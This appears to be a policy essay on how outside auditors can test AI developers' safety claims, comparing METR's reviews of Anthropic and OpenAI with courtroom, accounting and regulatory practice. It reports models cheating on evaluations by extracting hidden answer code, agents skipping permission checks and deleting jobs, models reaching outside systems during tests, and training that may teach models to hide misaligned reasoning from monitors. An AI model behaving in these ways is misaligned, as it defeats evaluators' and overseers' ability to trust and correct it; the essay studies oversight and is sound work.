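Lind and colleagues saw the tilt towards the weaker side as a possible strength, since the evidence lawyers happen to find may not represent all the evidence. They acknowledged that the tilt is a drawback when the evidence found is representative. Nobody in the experiment reached a verdict, so the results cannot show which arrangement leads to more correct decisions. The groups were small, with five to ten pairs each, and the experimenters formed the pairs afterwards because some students' opponents had been imaginary. The neutral lawyers could also buy facts from the same pool as the partisans. Auditors usually can't draw on the same evidence as the developer, so the slant in a real audit may well be larger, although an auditor who knows that the developer is partisan can allow for some of it.

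In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) measured whether decisions were correct. Two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee, and a hidden fact discredited the party who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and the referee only listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses. When only the party who deserved to lose knew the fact, the inquisitorial version brought it out more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue to it, the adversarial version did better.

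In the experiment, as in the example of the 20 safeguard tests, the opponent helped only when it had information. The experiment also suggests that an auditor should prefer to ask the questions when nobody outside the company has any idea what might be wrong, because an auditor who can question staff freely will probably learn more than one who listens to a debate. A critic who has a lead should be allowed to pursue it. But a single secret settled the dispute in the experiment, whereas an AI developer has thousands of documents, few of which would settle anything.

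Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the hidden fact never came out, referees in the adversarial version were more likely to divide the money equally. An auditor might be similarly tempted to call a risk moderate after hearing a developer argue that it is negligible and a critic argue that it is grave, even if neither has shown anything.

### Who could oppose a developer

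**An internal stress-testing team** has the best access. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own critique of the company's 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of it early in the review. The team's job is to find faults, but its members work for the company whose argument they are criticising and may share assumptions with the colleagues who wrote it. Internal critics can also fail even when they find faults. The FBI's field lawyers found plenty of errors, but headquarters did little with their reports. Sending the critique straight to an outside auditor is a sensible precaution against this.

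Outside questions are still necessary when a developer has an internal team, as one of Anthropic's checklist answers shows. The company first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may learn to stop revealing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic knew its first answer was wrong, so a duty of candour like Rule 3.3(d), which covers only what people already know, would not have helped.

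**Rival developers** know from their own models where to look for problems. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. VentureBeat reported that both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, which covered only models that were already public and did not include GPT-5. Neither company assessed the other's risk report or internal safeguards. A rival running tests like these can find bad behaviour that the developer's own tests missed, but it can't tell whether the developer knew about it.

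A rival has little reason to publicise a weakness it shares with a competitor, and it may soften its criticism so that the competitor does the same. OpenAI and Anthropic were more candid than this in their 2025 exercise. OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with requests about drugs and bioweapons. The companies also reported a weakness they shared, as the tests found worrying sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to users, in models from both. However, ChatGPT users had already complained about sycophancy and OpenAI had withdrawn updates that caused it, so the companies risked little by admitting it. A shared weakness that the public had not noticed would be a harder test of their candour.

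**Whistleblowers** may know something that everyone else has missed. An engineer who watched a colleague discard a bad test result could give an auditor the kind of clue that made the adversarial procedure work in the experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues. But the colleague might have had a good reason, which the engineer may not know or, if they have a grievance, may not mention. Employees who speak up also risk their jobs, so an auditor can't count on hearing from anyone.

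In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the sabotage report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. The answer was narrower than the question, since an employee could think the report misleading without believing that anyone had broken the policy. It also depended on employees having complained to the company and on the company reporting any complaints correctly. METR's other, more promising request was that Anthropic let employees read the company's checklist answers, so that someone who knew an answer was wrong would at least find out that the company had given it. METR also checked the answers by interviewing one employee who had not seen them.

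**A paid critic** would be hired to argue that a developer's safety case is wrong. The critic would want to find faults, as the partisans did in the 1973 experiment, and would need the same access as the people who wrote the report. A developer that chose and paid the critic would have a reason to pick a mild one, and a critic whose fee depended on the number of faults found would have a reason to exaggerate small ones.

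In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the judge that the other side has withheld something. They show that this can make decisions worse without suitable safeguards. AI developers can legitimately keep some information secret, so a critic could make almost any redaction look suspicious. One safeguard would be to require the critic to name the document or test behind each objection and to let the developer reply before the auditor decides.

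METR could try a modest version without hiring anyone. One of its six staff inside Anthropic could argue against the team's draft verdict, with the same access as the other five. METR would be paying the critic, so Anthropic could not choose a mild one, but the critic might still go easy on colleagues.

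## Testing what the developer says

An auditor has to decide which of the developer's statements to believe, whether or not a critic is involved. American trial courts have long faced this problem, because much of their evidence comes from witnesses, many of whom care who wins.

### How courts test a witness

Suppose the oven manufacturer calls its chief engineer, who testifies that the company knew of no fault in the thermostat. She must first swear or affirm to tell the truth, which makes a deliberate lie a crime. The Federal Rules of Evidence also require her to have personal knowledge of what she describes, so she can testify about tests she ran but normally not about tests she never saw.

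The bakery's lawyer then cross-examines the engineer. The lawyer may ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers, and may confront her with earlier statements that don't fit her testimony. The best question is probably what the company did to look for faults. If nobody searched the complaints file, the jury may learn almost nothing from her statement, even if it is true.

The manufacturer also plans to call a second engineer. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 615, if the bakery's lawyer asks, the judge must send the second engineer out of the courtroom while the first testifies. In *Geders v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court explained that this discourages witnesses from tailoring their stories to earlier testimony and helps to expose those who are not being candid. If both engineers say that the thermostat passed a heat test in March, their agreement is better evidence when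 the second has not heard the first. Since 2023, the rule has also expressly allowed the judge to forbid people to pass testimony on to excluded witnesses. However, a company may keep one officer or employee in the room as its representative.

These methods help much less when the witness doesn't know the answer, and in a large company many people may each know a small part of it. Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure addresses this before trial by letting the bakery list topics for questioning. The manufacturer must then choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person to answer with whatever the company knows or can reasonably find out. An AI developer that fills in an assurance checklist takes on a similar task, but voluntarily and without an oath.

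### The assurance checklist

METR introduced the checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It had tested the model's abilities and used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both kinds of evidence could mislead if OpenAI had trained the model in certain ways. METR couldn't see the training, so it asked OpenAI about the assumptions METR was making. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured abilities and monitoring results weren't misleading.

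Soon afterwards, METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist for its review of the company's sabotage report. METR published the ten assumptions, though not the answers. It asked for a brief explanation with each answer. Six of the assumptions, paraphrased here, show how much of the audit depended on the replies:

| Assumption | Audit conclusion that would fall if it were false |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its abilities in autonomy or AI research | That the model is unreliable at complex tasks, since low scores might reflect the training |
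| METR knows about any surprising features that add to the model's abilities, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies | That tests of a single copy show what the model can do in use |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next | That it could not plan something complex without leaving a trace in its chain of thought |
| The model was never penalised for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought | That innocent-looking reasoning is evidence of innocent aims |
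| Nobody has seen the model play dumb in tests at any stage of training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have caught it | That the test results, on both abilities and behaviour, can be taken at face value |
| METR's access is good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic has seen internally | That METR's own measurements are not too low |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a real example of the kind of feature in the second row, a "pro" setting in which the GPT-5 reasoning model uses extra computation in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in that setting because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy. Because OpenAI disclosed the setting, an auditor who disagreed could ask to test it, whereas an auditor who didn't know about it would have tested only the weaker version.

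An auditor can partly check some of the answers. For example, METR could compare its own test scores with the ones Anthropic published. But the best evidence about penalties on the chain of thought is in the training code and logs, and METR doesn't list either among the materials it received.

Five of the ten assumptions are about what is known or what anyone has observed. One, for example, is that there are "no known reasons" to think the evaluation results particularly misleading. A developer that had never looked for such reasons could truthfully confirm this, just as the engineer could truthfully deny knowing about a faulty thermostat. In the item about playing dumb, METR guarded against this problem by asking whether Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected the behavior. Adding the same kind of question would improve several of the other items.

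METR later used a questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. In June 2026 it reused the key claims, with updated answers from OpenAI, to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing questions saves both sides work and makes changed answers easier to notice. But the answers need to be updated for each model, because an answer that was true of one may be false of the next.

The answers mattered more in this evaluation because METR's main test had gone badly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more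 than 270. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI said it had not trained against the chain of thought. It also monitored its internal use of the model extensively and told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved. METR could see some of this misbehaviour in its own tests. But nothing METR lists as having received from OpenAI would have let it check the claim about training directly, and OpenAI had to approve the post. Anthropic had made a very similar claim the year before, which turned out to be wrong.

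### The answer that changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. One of its three main supporting claims was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim is much more secure if training never gave the model a reason to hide anything.

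METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team. METR sent the checklist early in the process and then asked for more detail on five subjects, including training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic had first answered that this pressure was negligible, and METR's request led it to correct that answer. Anthropic later described how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models in the public documentation for another model.

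Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) classifies the Opus 4 episode as a miscommunication. That would explain why a request for detail was so effective. If the people filling in the checklist did not know how the training worked but others at the company did, they had to ask those colleagues to provide the detail. The original question required only a yes or no and a brief explanation, which a busy employee can give from memory.

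The new answer gave METR a reason to doubt two parts of Anthropic's argument. METR thought the model might have learned not to put misaligned goals into words, so it could have such goals and show very little sign of them. It also thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR called both issues significant but still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. The correction therefore didn't change the conclusion, but it showed that one of the reasons for it was weaker than it had looked, and that reason would have mattered more with a more capable model.

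METR raised many other points. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, and Anthropic had addressed many of the old ones by changing its report. This exchange resembles cross-examination because each answer can prompt a harder question. But cross-examining lawyers usually have documents they can use to contradict the witness. METR had no document showing that Anthropic's first answer was wrong, so it depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly, which Anthropic did.

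Anthropic kept making mistakes with the chain of thought. Redwood Research recounts that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's work. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of training episodes for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's August estimates of the share of training episodes with such leaks, which range from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

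Anthropic admitted in the same report that it had previously believed almost all the sources of leakage were gone, and then found more. If METR had asked Anthropic the same question after each repair, every answer might have been honest but wrong. After one such correction, an auditor should ask how the developer searched for leaks as well as whether it knows of any.

### One interview and an unverified estimate

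METR asked to interview several employees about the checklist answers. Anthropic put out an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published the review in October. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

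Interviewing people who haven't seen the official answer follows the same logic as Rule 615. But it conflicts with METR's other safeguard, letting employees read the completed checklist, because employees who have read the answers are no longer suitable witnesses. The simplest solution is to interview employees first and circulate the answers afterwards.

A single interview is unlikely to expose a mistake that few staff would recognise. If 10% of the relevant staff would recognise a particular answer as wrong, interviewing one staff member at random would expose the mistake 10% of the time. METR would need seven interviews for a better-than-even chance, and 22 for a 90% chance. Choosing people by their jobs would be more efficient than choosing at random, provided the auditor knew which jobs mattered. Asking for volunteers is less reliable, since someone who knows something uncomfortable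 about their employer might not come forward.

Interviews are also a poor way to check a calculation. METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the increase between models in effective compute, the computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic gave METR a little information about the method at first and more later, including whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark fit projections made early in training. METR could not verify the estimates directly.

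Anthropic used this information to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model. METR described the information as especially important to its view of Opus 4's abilities. If the true increase in capability had been much larger, experience with the earlier model would have been a worse guide to the new one. METR had other evidence about Opus 4, including its own time-horizon tests, so its conclusion did not depend on the estimate alone. Still, the estimate is a good example of a number that an auditor may have to accept on trust even after questioning it at length.

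### What an honest developer does not know

All these methods work best when somebody at the company knows the truth, but in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that apparently nobody there had noticed for eleven months.

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, programs that screen conversations with its models and stop those that might help someone make a biological weapon. It also pays outside vendors whose workers talk to the models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of these workers' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the August risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with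 one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone who checked the log would have found no signs of trouble on these platforms.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although nobody reports reading a sample of the conversations Sonnet 5 did not flag.

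In its February risk report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Suppose an auditor had asked in February whether the classifiers covered all traffic. An honest employee would probably have said yes, even under oath. A second employee, interviewed separately, would probably have agreed, which would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Separating witnesses can expose a story they have coordinated, but it does not reveal a mistake they all share. A better question would have been when somebody last sent a forbidden request through the vendors' platforms, and what happened to it.

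The same risk report includes an incident that Anthropic cannot fully explain. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Even if Anthropic answered candidly, it could only give an auditor a guess about what the agent was trying to do.

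In another case, some of Anthropic's models reached real systems on the internet during evaluations. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, the earliest incident was in April 2026 and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic to review its evaluation transcripts, starting two days later on 23 July. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That may be too harsh, since a later routine review might have found them. An auditor who works with several developers could prompt such searches more systematically by asking each developer about failures that the others have already had.

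Anthropic has also tried checking its statements against its own records. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section it covered as candid overall, but one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic considered the criticisms fair. An AI system can search far more material in 24 minutes than a human interviewer could, and such a search might well have found the kind of miscommunication that affected the Opus 4 answer. But Anthropic built the reviewer and chose its instructions, and a search of the company's records can't find something the company failed to record.

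### Letters from management and letters from the bank

Financial auditors also depend on what their clients tell them, and they have rules about how far to rely on it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 2805 requires auditors of listed companies to obtain a letter in which senior managers, normally including the chief executive and the chief financial officer, confirm what they have told the auditor. They confirm, for example, that they have made all financial records available and disclosed any fraud they know of that involves management. The managers typically sign "to the best of our knowledge and belief", so the letter has the same weakness as the checklist items about what is known.

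The standard treats the letter as evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's other work, so the auditor must still count the stock even if the managers have confirmed how much there is. If other evidence contradicts a statement in the letter, the auditor must investigate and consider whether to keep relying on the managers' other statements. In the October 2025 review, this rule would have required METR to recheck the rest of the checklist once the answer about training pressure turned out to be wrong, because an honest mistake about one part of the training makes mistakes about other parts more likely.

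The auditor checks some facts with an outsider. Another of the board's standards, AS 2310, normally requires the auditor to verify a company's bank balance by asking the bank or looking directly at the bank's own records. An auditor who writes to the bank chooses which accounts to ask about, sends the request and receives the reply. The company may have to authorise the bank to answer, but it must not handle the correspondence, which it could intercept or alter.

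The accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, included large cash balances that a trustee was supposedly holding in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had failed for more than three years to ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to have there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

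Wirecard later claimed that the money was in two banks in the Philippines. EY also received documents confirming those balances, but the banks said that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed, about a quarter of the company's total assets. It filed for insolvency a week later. The American standards did not govern this audit, but the case shows why they exist. EY had paperwork for the money year after year, but more paperwork from the same people would not have helped because EY needed an answer from the bank.

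A wrong checklist answer that the company itself corrects is very different from a forged bank statement. But almost all of METR's information in the October 2025 review came through Anthropic, which wrote the answers, supplied the documents and issued the call for volunteers. The closest thing to the outside confirmation an auditor gets from a bank was a conversation with Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic gave METR permission to ask Apollo what it had observed.

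Other outsiders could confirm some of what a developer says. A cloud provider could tell an auditor how much computing time a developer had bought, which would help the auditor check an estimate of effective compute. The check would be incomplete, because effective compute also depends on how efficient the developer's algorithms are, which the cloud provider doesn't know.

The vendors in the classifier case might have been more useful. Their workers had open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models every day, and some workers were assigned to try to get dangerous answers. In late 2025, an auditor could have written to a few vendors and asked whether anything ever blocked those attempts. The vendors would probably have needed Anthropic's permission to reply, as a bank needs its customer's. Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to refuse, since it believed the classifiers were working.

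## Compelling evidence and penalising its absence

In 2025, METR could interview Anthropic employees only if they were willing to talk. In a lawsuit, the bakery's lawyer can choose which of the oven manufacturer's engineers to question under oath, and a judge can penalise the manufacturer for hiding or destroying documents. No private auditor has these powers, although governments have recently gained some of them over AI developers.

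### What a litigant can demand

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each side to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, unless it is privileged, such as confidential legal advice. Under Rule 34, the bakery sends a written request, perhaps for every internal email about the thermostat since 2020, and the manufacturer normally has 30 days to respond. The manufacturer may object, but it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything on those grounds. Documents containing trade secrets are not automatically exempt, but the judge can limit who sees them, for example to the bakery's lawyers and experts.

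If the manufacturer still refuses, the bakery can ask for a court order, and Rule 37 lets the judge penalise disobedience. The judge may treat the disputed fact as proved, bar the manufacturer from offering evidence about it, or enter a default judgment, which means the bakery wins without proving its case. State courts have similar powers. In 2021, judges in Texas and Connecticut entered default judgments against the broadcaster Alex Jones because he repeatedly failed to hand over evidence in defamation suits brought by families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting. Juries then decided only how much he owed.

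A judge can also match the penalty to the missing evidence. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), foreign insurers denied that a Pennsylvania court had power over them but refused to produce documents about their business there. The trial judge treated the necessary connection to Pennsylvania as established. The Supreme Court approved, reasoning that the refusal justified presuming that the insurers' objection had no merit. It also required any sanction to relate to the particular claim that the missing evidence concerned.

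Lost evidence is harder to deal with, because the judge may not know whether anyone meant to lose it. Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit, lost by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to repair the harm. But the judge may draw an adverse inference or enter a default judgment only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The committee that drafted the rule explained that information lost through carelessness could have helped either side, including the one that lost it.

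Google failed to preserve employees' internal chats in its dispute with Epic Games over its app store. The chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody changed a setting, and Google let each employee decide which ones to keep. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation. He told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

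However, discovery covers only evidence that already exists, and mostly only what someone requests. Under Rule 34, the bakery can demand the thermostat and test it, but it cannot make the manufacturer run a new test or write a new report. Each side must disclose, without being asked, the documents it may use to support its own case, but can usually hold back harmful ones until asked. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when a party expects a lawsuit, so a company that routinely deletes its emails before then risks little.

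Both gaps would have mattered in the case of Anthropic's disabled classifiers. Anthropic could not have produced the missing log entries, because they did not exist, and only someone who already doubted the log would have thought to demand the conversations themselves.

### Favourable evidence in the prosecutor's files

Criminal defendants have weaker rights to discovery than the bakery, but prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defence, even if the defence doesn't know to ask for it. This duty began with the case of John Brady, who admitted taking part in a robbery in Maryland but said that his companion, Donald Boblit, had killed the victim. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecutor showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady was sentenced to death.

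In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds important evidence favouring the accused after the defence requests it violates due process, even in good faith. Later decisions removed the need for a request. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court also made prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence known only to the police, which requires them to find out what the police know. A similar duty to ask colleagues might have prevented Anthropic's wrong first answer about training pressure.

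But the prosecutor decides what to disclose, usually without anyone checking the file. The evidence must also be material, which since 1985 has meant that there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. A prosecutor must therefore predict before the trial how much a document would matter to a defence they may not fully know, while believing that the defendant is guilty. An AI developer that believes its model is safe would have similar trouble deciding which results an auditor might consider important.

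The National Registry of Exonerations records people whom American courts or officials have cleared after conviction. In a 2020 report on its first 2,400 cases, the Registry found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them.

This does not mean that officials conceal such evidence in 44% of all prosecutions, or even of all wrongful convictions. Finding a concealed document is often what gets a conviction overturned, which makes these cases more likely to enter the registry. But successful concealment keeps other cases out. Depending on which effect is larger, very different rates of concealment could produce the same figure:

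| Invented rates for 1,000 wrongful convictions | Discovery helps most | Successful concealment matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with concealed evidence | 100 | 700 |
| Share of those that end in exoneration | 21% | 2% |
| Share of the other cases that end in exoneration | 3% | 6% |
| Concealment among exonerations | 21 of 48, or 44% | 14 of 32, or 44% |

The registry also contains a large share of murder and sexual assault cases, which receive more attention after conviction than minor offences. Its figure is still good evidence that a legal duty to disclose does not guarantee disclosure. The known errors in AI audits have the same limitation. METR learned about the missing survey answer and the training pressure because Anthropic told it, so those cases cannot show how often developers give wrong answers that nobody corrects.

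### What the European Union can compel

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers resembling discovery over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

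If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, its AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do this and to demand access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* also allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to developers that refuse information or access and to those that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", intentionally or negligently. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that the 3% maximum for Google's parent company is more than €9 billion. It also gives a lower ceiling for refused requests,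 which the official text does not include.

A developer can be fined for a negligent mistake that would not justify an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). If Anthropic had given its first answer about training pressure to the Commission under these powers, it might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care. The risk of a fine gives developers a good reason to check their answers before sending them, but it could also make them answer as narrowly as possible or hesitate to admit a mistake. Anthropic faced no such risk when it corrected its answer to METR.

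The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force a few days earlier, did not delay them. It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those the Act lists for sensitive uses, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

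According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission also adopted detailed rules on access, which entered into force on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluator may get every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the weights and the computers that run the model. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the tests.

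Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about AI agents that broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the Office acted after it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. METR can also judge a developer's documents insufficient, but its next step is to ask again.

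These powers are untested, and their reach is uncertain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. One possible reason is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, which may not include models still in testing. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will have the least power over internal models, which the public also knows the least about.

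The Commission may also struggle to find evaluators. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most powerful models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule does not automatically exclude METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, but the work that gave them their experience is also a reason to doubt their independence.

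A developer can meet many of its duties under the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their most powerful models. Signatories are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none. If they find none, they must take account of the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a mild penalty for missing evidence, although the developer applies it to itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. Christoph reports that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

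### What American governments can compel

No federal statute gives an American agency comparable powers over frontier AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these companies now include Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The government also has an evaluation framework, but the executive order behind it rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials would not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence developers are asked to provide.

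California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can use existing powers to subpoena documents in an investigation.

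The ban on false statements isn't limited to published ones, so it could apply to a developer that knowingly gives METR a false checklist answer about a catastrophic risk, though no court appears to have decided this. The good-faith exemption would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's. The ban would not help an auditor whose questions the developer ignored, because silence is not usually a false statement.

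New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules on safety frameworks and false statements, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires a developer to give an outside auditor access.

People who sue a developer can use ordinary discovery. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers may be able to demand emails and test logs that OpenAI's auditors never see. But the lawyers can demand only what is relevant to that incident, and a protective order could prevent them from sharing it.

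None of these laws gives a private auditor a right to documents just because it is auditing the developer. In Europe, an auditor could use the Commission's powers only if the Commission appointed it. Elsewhere, it can insist on only the access the developer promised in their contract. METR even allowed the companies in its four-developer pilot to withdraw without the public finding out.

### Promises to work with auditors

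American policy instead relies heavily on voluntary promises. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they made that year. The average score was only a little over half of the available points. The researchers judged publicly disclosed behaviour, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it publicly could lose points. This gives companies a small penalty for silence, but the researchers have no power to make them answer.

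On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of writing the steps into law later.

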